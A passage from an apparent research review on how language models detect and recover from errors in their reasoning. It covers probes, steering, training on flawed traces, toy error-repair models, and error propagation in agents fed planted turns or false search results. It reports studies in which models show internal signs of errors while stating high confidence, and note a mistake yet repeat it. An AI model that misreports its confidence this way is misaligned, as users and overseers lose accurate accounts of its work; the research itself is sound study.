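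Some of the cues were unrelated to style or content. Testing software had left hidden tags in certain transcripts written by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence of tampering. It disowned 34% of chat transcripts with the tags in place and 10% without them. When models simply had to continue a conversation containing a planted turn, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever said without being asked that the turn was not theirs, and they did so rarely.

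### What activations reveal about errors

The models Napa and colleagues tested could hardly tell a paraphrased trace from an intact one, but von Recum and colleagues' classifier could recognize paraphrased text almost perfectly from a reasoning model's activations. The two studies used different models and tests, but the gap suggests that a model's activations can contain information about its text that the model doesn't report when asked.

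The usual tool for finding such information is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on many traces, record the vector of activations *h* at a chosen token and layer, and label each trace, for example as right or wrong. They then fit a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

estimated chance of an error = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the formula also works on new traces, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. A common score for a probe is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

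Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect models' own errors from activations at the end of traces for 100 competition mathematics problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave its wrong traces an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. They conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the wrong traces.

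The 0.95 is the best result on new problems. The other four models tested on them scored between 0.72 and 0.85, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the top of that range. The stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.67, which makes it slightly more informative than the two averages suggest.

#### An error or a hard problem?

A probe could reach a high score by recognizing hard problems, on which the model usually fails, without detecting any error. This is a serious possibility because Yuan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.79 from the activations at the end of the first step alone. They say that the model knows from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, but many traces cannot have gone wrong by then, so a probe that predicts failure at that point is not necessarily detecting a mistake.

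To separate errors from problem difficulty, the study sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error estimate was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones. Two other models showed similar gaps, while the gap in Qwen2.5-14B was small. Each comparison uses only the 13 to 24 problems that had both right and wrong traces. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, wrong traces did not score higher than right ones, so its probe may be detecting only difficulty.

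Another experiment points to the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to pick the one with the lowest estimated chance of error.

| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one of the 12 was right | 88% | 91% |

The probe did little better than chance in one model and slightly worse in the other. If it could detect errors within a problem with close to 0.95 reliability, it should have found most of the correct solutions. Much of its success across problems therefore probably comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

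The claim that the error is invisible in the text is also too strong. Yuan and colleagues based it on a classifier that looks at which words a trace contains, which scored 0.59 on first steps. Such a classifier can't do arithmetic, so a reader who checked the calculations might see errors it misses.

#### Probes after a planted error

Planted errors avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know where the mistake is. Jia and Mu probed the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT before, at and after the planted step to predict whether the model would recover silently, correct the error or propagate it. The best probe was right in 75.3% of cases, 8.1 points more than always guessing the most common outcome. A probe that only separated silent recovery from the other two outcomes was right in 79.4% of cases, 12.2 points above the same baseline.

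Task difficulty could again explain part of the result. Gemma recovered silently from nearly all errors in GSM8K, so a probe that only detected grade-school word problems could predict silent recovery for them and nearly always be right.

The probes' measured accuracy also depended on how the replies were labelled. Jia and Mu first sorted the replies with a keyword rule, and a probe predicted the three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the rule with a language model's judgements, the same kind of probe was only 75.0% accurate. The rule had partly sorted replies by the kind of planted text, which the probe could easily detect. Against 198 human labels, the probe for silent recovery was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing silent recovery.

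These probes predict what the model will do after an error. Propagation would include both a model that failed to notice the error and one that noticed it but will carry on, so the predictions do not show which happened.

### Whether changing the activations changes the outcome

To find out whether a signal affects what the model writes, researchers can alter it and see what happens. In activation steering, they choose a direction *d* in the space of activations and add a multiple of it while the model is writing:

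*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The direction often comes from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative value reverses its direction. If the model uses the signal, a change of the right size along this direction should alter its behaviour, but an equally large change in a random direction should not.

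Jia and Mu steered Gemma along a direction that their probe associated with propagation. Across 11,556 generations, steering did not reliably change how the model responded to planted errors at any layer or strength they tried, and it had no more effect than steering along random directions. When they steered along eight directions at once, the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of propagation (25%). Silent recoveries hardly changed under any setting.

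Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the error direction from the activations. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest removal lowered it by 6 points in the smaller model. Replacing half of a wrong trace's activations with those from a right trace reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 0%, which shows only that the mixture broke the model.

They also prompted the models to try again. Even when they did this only after answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by one point, from 60% to 61% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 71% in the 7-billion-parameter model. This repaired about one wrong answer in 30 or 40. Knowing exactly which answers were wrong would therefore have helped these models very little. The result agrees with Tsui's finding that small models correct few of their own errors even when those errors appear in a user's message.

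#### Directions that do affect correction

Steering has worked better in two other experiments. The first was informal and used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A researcher cut traces about halfway through, changed the last number in each, and compared the average activations with those for the unchanged text. Holding the activations at a high value along the resulting direction made the model object to text without mistakes, and holding them at a low value made it ignore a planted mistake. The direction became active at the wrong number, before the model replied. In at least one case, it was strongly active at a mistake the model had made on its own and never corrected.

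That last case fits the description of noticing an error without repairing it, but the evidence is thin. The researcher kept only the 44% of examples in which the changed number made words such as "Wait" clearly more likely. The direction may therefore represent a readiness to object as much as the presence of an error, and it is unknown how often the direction is active at correct steps.

Tsui derived a direction from conversational role rather than from errors. For each problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the same error, once in the model's own reply and once in the user's message, and averaged the differences. Subtracting this direction pushes the model towards treating its own text as the user's. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then recovered from errors in its own reply.

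| Condition | GSM8K-SC | SCLI5 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 14% |
| Steering at strength 3 | 26% | 49% |
| Steering at strength 5 | 31% | 27% |
| Error in the user's message, no steering | 65% | 80% |

On GSM8K-SC, a random direction of the same length left recovery below 3%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to almost zero. Tsui computed the direction from GSM8K-SC alone, so its effect on SCLI5 shows that it also works on other questions. At the highest strength, the model occasionally wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to its earlier text.

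Correction prompted by steering is stronger evidence than a probe can give that the model had usable knowledge, because the text it was given did not change. It does not show that the model had already detected the error, since steering may have started a check that would not otherwise have happened. The word "Wait" seems to prompt correction through a different mechanism, because it barely moves the activations along the conversational-role direction. For planted errors that a model without reasoning training can correct, the simplest explanation of why they propagate is that the model does not check.

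### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe is trained to find whatever combination of activations best predicts a label, whether or not later layers of the network use that combination. A signal can therefore predict failure even if the model never uses it. For example, it can be a by-product of other processing, such as the greater uncertainty that comes with a hard problem. Yuan and colleagues compare such a signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever without curing it.

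In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used one signal in its activations but apparently not another. The first measured how surprising the latest token was, and steering along it changed the model's uncertainty about the next token as expected. The second measured that uncertainty directly. It was just as easy to read from the activations, but steering along it had only a marginal effect when the model was continuing its own text.

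They then asked the model whether someone had planted the opening of its answer. In one example, the user asked the model to think of a food, and the planted opening began to describe haggis. The model reached its verdict by comparing the topic of the answer with information stored at the tokens of the user's question. When the researchers replaced this information with that from a question about haggis, the model stopped reporting the planted opening. The reverse manipulation made it report planted text where there was none. The part of the change in stored information that lay along the measures of surprise and uncertainty had no effect on the verdict.

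A planted passage can therefore make a model less certain without that uncertainty influencing its answer when someone asks about the passage. G. and Lindsey planted unexpected topics and text from other models, not false steps, so it is not yet clear whether a wrong sum would have the same effect.

A failed intervention does not prove that a signal goes unused, either. The model may spread the relevant information over several directions or layers, and a crude intervention may do more harm than good. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports much more success with changing activations. The researchers ran a model on a GSM8K problem with step-by-step reasoning, then copied the activations at a single token into a second run that prompted it for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of problems correctly when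 it had to answer immediately. For 99.5% of problems, at least one such transfer led it to the right answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 problems on which its own reasoning had failed.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried every token of the trace at about half of the model's layers and needed only one success per problem. When they replaced the activations behind successful transfers with random vectors of the same length, 21% of those transfers still led to the right answer. Transfers also worked most often from the earliest quarter of the trace, before the model had done most of the calculations. In many cases, the copied activations may have prompted the model to reason step by step rather than given it a solution hidden in its failed trace.

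## Training models on traces with planted errors

Unlike steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes, training changes the model itself. Researchers can therefore study what produces recovery by training copies of one model on different material and comparing how well each copy recovers. Most of these experiments use one of two set-ups.

In the supervised set-up, researchers write the recovery and the model learns to imitate it:

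1. They replace one step of a correct trace with a wrong step.
2. After it they add an admission, such as "Ah! I made a mistake", and then the original correct step.
3. They train the model to predict the text, but leave the wrong step out of the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces.

If the trace consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

−Σ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | question, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

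summed over every token outside the wrong step. The model still reads the wrong step when it predicts what comes next, but it doesn't learn to write such steps.

In the reinforcement learning set-up, nobody writes the recovery:

1. Researchers place a flawed opening in the model's turn.
2. The model writes several continuations.
3. A program gives each continuation a reward, *r*, that depends only on whether the final answer is right.
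4. Training makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, a common version of this method, the weight of each continuation is (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation calculated over the continuations of the same problem. If the continuations are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. A flawed opening can therefore help simply by making an easy problem hard enough to produce some failures.

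### Imitating the correction of planted errors

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* used the supervised set-up to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In one multiplication trace, a wrong carry changes the sum of 9872 and 86380 from 96252 to 106252. One copy of each model learned from correct traces only, and the other from a mixture in which 20% of the traces contained one to four planted errors.

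On 1,000 new problems per task, the copies trained with planted errors gained less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 gained about 10 points and Gemma 3 gained nothing.

The researchers then tested recovery from planted errors and from errors made by the copy trained on correct traces. The copy's errors stood in for the model's own mistakes.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
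|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Qwen recognized many natural multiplication errors that it failed to correct. In some of these cases, it noted a mistake and then wrote the same wrong result again. The paper inconsistently reports that models almost always repeated the mistake when they recognized an error without correcting it, and that Qwen did so in 25% of its failures to correct. Out of 100 natural errors, the 25% figure implies about 15 repetitions among the 38 that Qwen recognized but did not correct.

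The researchers attribute the poor transfer to a mismatch between planted errors and the model's own. The planted errors looked realistic. When the researchers generated 10,000 planted candidates for each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, 95% to 99% of the natural errors had an exact match among their candidates. The mismatch must therefore lie in where the errors occur. Planted errors fall on random steps, which the model can often do correctly, whereas natural errors fall on steps the model has just got wrong, so redoing them may well give the same result. The model may also have learned to flag written results that differ from what it would compute itself, which would catch planted errors but not its own. This last explanation is conjecture, since the researchers don't establish the mechanism.

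They also considered whether multiplication was a poor test, because checking a product is about as hard as computing it. So they added Sudoku, where checking a move is easier than finding one, but Qwen recognized even fewer natural errors there than in multiplication.

The study did not train any model on the model's own errors, so it cannot show that better-matched errors would have solved the problem. It also did not train any model with reinforcement learning, although it presents its results as helping to explain why that method works.

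### Rewarding recovery from a flawed opening

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, used the reinforcement learning set-up on problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a flawed first step for each problem they used. Some steps contained a calculation error, such as a dropped term or flipped sign, and others a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. In a problem about a regular heptagon, the planted step gives the interior angle of a regular *n*-sided polygon as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. The planted one would make each angle of the heptagon an impossible 252 degrees.

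They trained copies of Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on 500 problems, with two continuations per problem, and tested each copy on 100 other problems.

| Training | Accuracy on clean problems | Accuracy after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Clean problems only | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

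Training with both kinds of error gave a recovery rate of 24% against 19%, a difference of five problems, and each figure has a standard error of about four points. The abstract calls this improvement substantial, but Amjith and colleagues concede later in the paper that the error bars overlap too much for a strong conclusion. Their suggestion that clean training makes models more susceptible to errors is based on a difference of one problem (19% against 20%), and the ranking of the two error types is based on a difference of two. The results do suggest that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at recovering from errors.

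*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* gives stronger evidence, using the model's own wrong openings. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempted each MATH training problem 128 times. The researchers selected 2,147 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 attempts and kept the opening of one wrong answer to each, up to the point where about half of all continuations still succeeded. They trained the model from these openings and compared it with three other models. The last two columns show how accuracy changed when a model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong or right answers.

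| Training | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Change after a wrong opening (points) | Change after a right opening (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | −12.0 | +20.0 |
| Same problems, no opening | 40.7% | −13.1 | +16.5 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | −16.9 | +19.1 |
| Same problems, wrong openings | 44.5% | −6.5 | +12.1 |

Training on new problems of medium difficulty improved accuracy on ordinary problems almost as much as training on wrong openings did, so this gain may come mostly from training at a useful level of difficulty. Recovery improved only with training on wrong openings. After training on the medium-difficulty problems, a wrong opening lowered the model's accuracy more than it had before training.

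Training on wrong openings also lowered the model's accuracy after right openings, from 70.3% of problems solved to 65.5%. The model had apparently become too likely to abandon good reasoning. A test that used only corrupted traces would not have shown this drop.

### Correction traces from reasoning models

Tsui tested whether models fail to correct their own replies because their training data contains few examples of correction. Tsui began by counting words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in eight post-training datasets. The table shows the number per example.

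| Dataset | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback and Tulu 3 (each) | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

The last two datasets consist of traces written by reasoning models. These traces are much longer than ordinary replies, and "but" has many uses besides correction, so the counts exaggerate the contrast. The datasets also don't divide perfectly, because s1K-1.1 was built to teach long reasoning too but has a median of zero.

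Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, which had no planted errors. The model's blind spot for errors in its own reply fell by 76.0% on average.

| Test set | Own reply, before | Own reply, after | User's message, before | User's message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% |
| GSM8K-SC | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% |
| PRM800K-SC | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% |

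Part of the reduction in the blind spot is misleading, because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message on two of the three sets. On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot fell from 0.97 to 0.35, but it would have fallen only to 0.44 if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65%. Most of the improvement is still real, since recovery from errors in the model's own reply rose sharply on every set.

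More than 98% of the training traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics. This fits Tsui's finding that "Wait" often prompts models to use knowledge they already have. DeepSeek trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the corresponding Llama models. A few thousand traces therefore produced most of the reduction seen with 600,000, although the larger set also taught the models to reason at length.

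### Learning from a model's own failed branches

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained models to return to an earlier step after a failure. The method has three stages:

1. The model learns from correct solutions.
2. It explores other continuations, while a program that knows the rules of the task checks each action.
3. The model trains on the successful branches and on the failed ones. For a failed branch, the text to imitate is a command to go back to the last sound step, with the reason for the failure.

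The researchers repeat the exploration and training several times. When the trained model issues the command, the software deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note about what went wrong.

In the hidden-graph task, a model looks for a path from a start to a goal but sees only the moves available from its current position. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The table shows the share of problems solved.

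| Task | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained on failed branches too |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The gain is largest on the hidden graph because no model can determine the right path in advance, so it has to try moves and back out of dead ends. The task also reveals each dead end, so the model doesn't have to detect the error itself, which is the hardest part of error correction. By contrast, a model that adds 42 and 14 incorrectly gets no signal that it made a mistake.

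When Beresnev and colleagues tripled the training on failed branches in Sudoku, the model chose better points to backtrack to but usually solved fewer puzzles.

### Why the results differ

In the two Sudoku experiments, training on the model's own failures raised accuracy by 17 or 18 points, while training on planted errors raised it by at most about 10. A model's own errors therefore seem to make better training material, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Beresnev and colleagues used a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, and their software removed the failed steps. In the planted-error study, the wrong step stayed in the text as the model continued.

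In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared sources of error by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning from different kinds of misleading openings. They lengthened the openings as the model got better at recovering from them.

| Opening used in training | Average on five reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers the model wrote before training | 40.7% |
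| Wrong answers from a weaker model | 42.2% |

The model's own errors were hardly more useful than random tokens, although differences of a point or two could be due to chance. This may be because the errors stopped misleading the model as it trained. In a separate run with openings of fixed length, the model's own old errors lowered accuracy by 14.9 points on average, compared with 6.9 for the weaker model's. Late in training, its own errors lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, less than the 3.9 for the weaker model's. An error seems to be useful for training only while it still misleads the model being trained, regardless of which model made it.

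Other results also suggest that fresh errors work better. In *Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, the model stopped improving after a while, and collecting new wrong answers from the improved model raised its average from 44.5% to 45.0%. Beresnev and colleagues trained a new copy of their model once on all the failures collected during the repeated exploration. It solved 69% to 74% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 81% to 82% for the models that had alternated between exploring and training.

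Reinforcement learning keeps the recoveries current because the model writes new continuations throughout training. It also rewards any route to the right answer, including silent recovery or a fresh start. The supervised planted-error study taught one fixed phrase followed by the original step. This difference may matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used only supervised training, but the model wrote both the errors and the recoveries. They cut its wrong answers off halfway, sampled five continuations of each, and trained on those that reached the right answer, excluding the wrong opening from the loss.

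Supervised training on the model's own recoveries from wrong openings raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 37.5%, while training on the same number of correct traces raised it to 34.7%. Across seven benchmarks and two model sizes, the advantage over correct traces was 0.3 to 3.3 points. This suggests that such training can help, but part of the advantage may come from harder problems, since every wrong opening came from a problem the model had failed at least once. Chen and colleagues also did not check that each opening contained a mistake. None of these studies trained the same model on the same errors by both methods.

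Recovery and ordinary performance also need separate tests. Qwen learned to correct 99% of planted multiplication errors, but its accuracy on new problems rose only slightly. It already solved 92% of those problems after training on correct traces, which left little room to improve, and it corrected far fewer natural errors than planted ones. A model can also solve more problems without using the recovery it has learned. In Blocksworld, a model trained on failed branches solved nearly 700 tasks that a copy trained only on correct solutions could not, but going back to an earlier step helped in only about 11% of them.

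## What recovery rates imply for errors in long chains and agent tasks

A recovery rate measures how often a model recovers from a single error, or at most a few. A long proof or agent task can have hundreds of steps, any of which can go wrong, so success depends on how often the model makes errors as well as how often it repairs them. Injection experiments measure only the repair rate, because the researchers supply the errors.

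### A toy model with two rates

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two rates combine. After each step, a chain of reasoning is either right or wrong. If it is right, the next step introduces an error with probability *e*. If it is wrong, the next step repairs it with probability *r*. Without repair, the chain is right after *n* steps only if every step was right:

accuracy without repair = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

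With repair, let *p*ₙ be the chance that the chain is right after *n* steps. Either it was right already and no error came in, or it was wrong and the model repaired it:

*p*ₙ = (1 − *e*) *p*ₙ₋₁ + *r* (1 − *p*ₙ₋₁)

In the long run, the model makes errors as fast as it repairs them, so *e* × *p* = *r* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *r* / (*e* + *r*). For a chain that starts out right, the full solution is

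*p*ₙ = *r* / (*e* + *r*) + [*e* / (*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ

The table shows the results for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Repair rate *r* | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.02 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

Without repair, long chains almost always fail. With even a modest repair rate, accuracy levels off as the chain gets longer. The level depends only on the ratio of the repair rate *r* to the error rate *e*, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can repair them at a tenth of the rate and end up equally accurate.

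### Estimating the repair rate from an injection experiment

Suppose a model recovers from 90% of planted errors and has ten steps left after each one. If it makes no new errors, it fails only by missing the planted error ten times in a row. Then (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.1, and

*r* = 1 − 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.21

If a model recovers from 90% of errors with ten steps left, and its error rate is 1%, its long-run accuracy is 95%. If it had a hundred steps left, the same 90% would imply a chance of recovery at each step (*r*) of 0.023 and a long-run accuracy of 69%. A recovery rate therefore means little for long tasks unless the number of remaining steps is known. Researchers also count steps differently. A step in a GSM8K solution is usually one equation, while a step in Liao and colleagues' traces could be thousands of tokens long.

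A clean control supplies the missing error rate. In the toy model, the accuracy drop with *m* steps left is (1 − *e* − *r*)ᵐ, and it follows that

long-run accuracy = *A*(corrupted) / (1 − accuracy drop)

GPT-4o-mini's scores in Aravindan and Kejriwal's arithmetic test (0.98 clean, 0.73 corrupted) give 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.02), or 97%. A test on 100 grade-school problems cannot support a literal reading of that figure, which would mean that this small model could follow a chain of any length and be right 97% of the time.

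The extrapolation depends on three assumptions:

- **Constant rates:** *e* and *r* stay the same from the first step to the last.
- **Independence:** the next step depends on whether the chain is right now, but not on how many errors came before.
- **Representative errors:** the model repairs its own errors as readily as planted ones.

The third is doubtful, because small models correct few of the errors in their own solutions. Experiments on longer tasks test the other two.

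### The 2023 argument that errors swamp recovery

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used essentially the same model to argue that language models would fail at long tasks. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem that requires many dependent steps. They also proved that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong chain recovers with probability at most *c*, accuracy approaches a limit no higher than *c* / (*c* + ε) as the chain grows. This is the toy model's *r* / (*e* + *r*), with *c* in place of *r* and ε in place of *e*. They argued that *c* is far smaller than ε in such tasks, which puts the limit near zero.

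A language model can recover from a wrong step because it can read the question and all its earlier steps. If it has added 42 and 14 buttons and got 54, it can add them again and get 56. The argument for a small *c* assumes that each step uses only the result of the previous one. In that case, the model could recover only by chance, by making a second mistake that happened to cancel the first.

In the puzzles and the optimization problem, Dziri and colleagues found that models often wrote a correct value that did not follow from the preceding work, and called this a restoration error. In one multiplication test, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the working. The researchers took these cases as signs that the models had memorized answers. Memorized answers may not help with unfamiliar problems, but these cases show that an error in the written steps often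 did not carry through to the result.

They also argued that choosing words one at a time limits a model's ability to recover. Reasoning models still write this way, yet most of those that von Recum and colleagues tested almost always recovered from an early wrong step in mathematics, and the strongest also withstood repeated errors. These models' recovery is clearly not due to luck on problems they can already solve. The proof still holds, and its pessimistic conclusion applies wherever repair is much rarer than error.

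### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the version without repair. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point in step accuracy makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula assumes constant step accuracy, but their experiments showed that this assumption fails.

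One task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. When they answered without written reasoning, all but the smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. By the fifteenth turn, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

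Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the conversation's growing length or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. But all the models, including the largest, made more new errors as the number of errors in the history increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

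This violates the assumptions that errors are independent and that *e* is constant. In the toy model, suppose that *r* is 0.2 and that earlier errors raise *e* from 0.01 to 0.05. Long-run accuracy then falls from 95% to 80%, even though the model repairs errors at the same rate. The experiment did not test whether an error still has this effect after the model has explicitly corrected it.

#### Why thinking helped

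Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition, and their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software removes their thinking from earlier turns. The traces fit the second explanation, since the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

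The problem can sometimes be reduced without training. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved the accuracy of a model without thinking. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but in many tasks it would delete necessary information. Asking models to check their previous total before each addition helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

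Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could complete in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. The large models tested without written reasoning completed no more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, its result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But it may have made more errors and corrected them as it went, and we can't tell which happened from a score based on the final total.

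#### Repeated mistakes and lasting ones

The repair rate can also change. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation in which the assistant had already answered the same question wrongly one to ten times without the user objecting. In three small open models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

The models also repeated the planted answer more often as the number of planted replies grew. GPQA questions have four options, so a wrong option chosen at random would match the planted one a third of the time. Among seven open models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched it after two planted replies, and 75% to 99% after ten. These conversations repeat one finished answer, so they resemble a chain that keeps confirming the same mistake more than one that contains several different mistakes. They still show that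 *r* can fall as an error gets older and is repeated.

A model that makes no errors of its own on a long task can still fail to correct an injected one. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without thinking and number each one. In 20 ordinary runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's own output to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs of this test, the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct itself. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

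An injection experiment would therefore give this counter a recovery rate of zero, even though it never failed without an injected error. A low recovery rate doesn't necessarily predict failure if the model almost never makes that kind of error. In another part of the same task, recognizing repeated records, the model made mistakes several times as often after step 200 as before, partly because the longest gaps between repeats occurred only late in the task. A single value of *e* for the whole task would hide these differences.

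### Errors in what an agent reads

An agent's history contains its actions and the replies it received, as well as its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and found that the agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. These figures are estimates because the researchers had to read the runs and judge which earlier steps had caused the trouble.

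Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect directly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of cases with no failed actions in the history, but in only 6.7% of cases where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could cause both the failures and the poor results, so the researchers also inserted failed actions into unfinished runs. These actions changed nothing in the simulated house and used none of the agent's remaining moves. As a control, the researchers inserted neutral turns of the same length.

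| Turns inserted | Change after failed actions (points) | Change after neutral turns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 | −0.9 to −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 | −3.0 to −3.8 |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

The content of the failures lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the effect of added length. This extra loss did not clearly grow from one failure to three, so the result supports a lasting effect of errors in the history but gives little evidence that the effect compounds. With three insertions, about two thirds of the total loss came from added text alone.

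Wang and colleagues also deleted failed actions from histories. Removing one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, though in a different set of runs. Deletion also shortens the text, so the gains may not come only from removing the errors.

#### A false fact in a search result

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) placed the error in a document the agent retrieved. The agents, built on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered questions that require several searches, each using what the previous one found. The researchers changed one fact in the results of the first, second or third search and let the agent continue.

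| Search with the changed fact | Cases | Right answer | Answer contained the false fact | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Third | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

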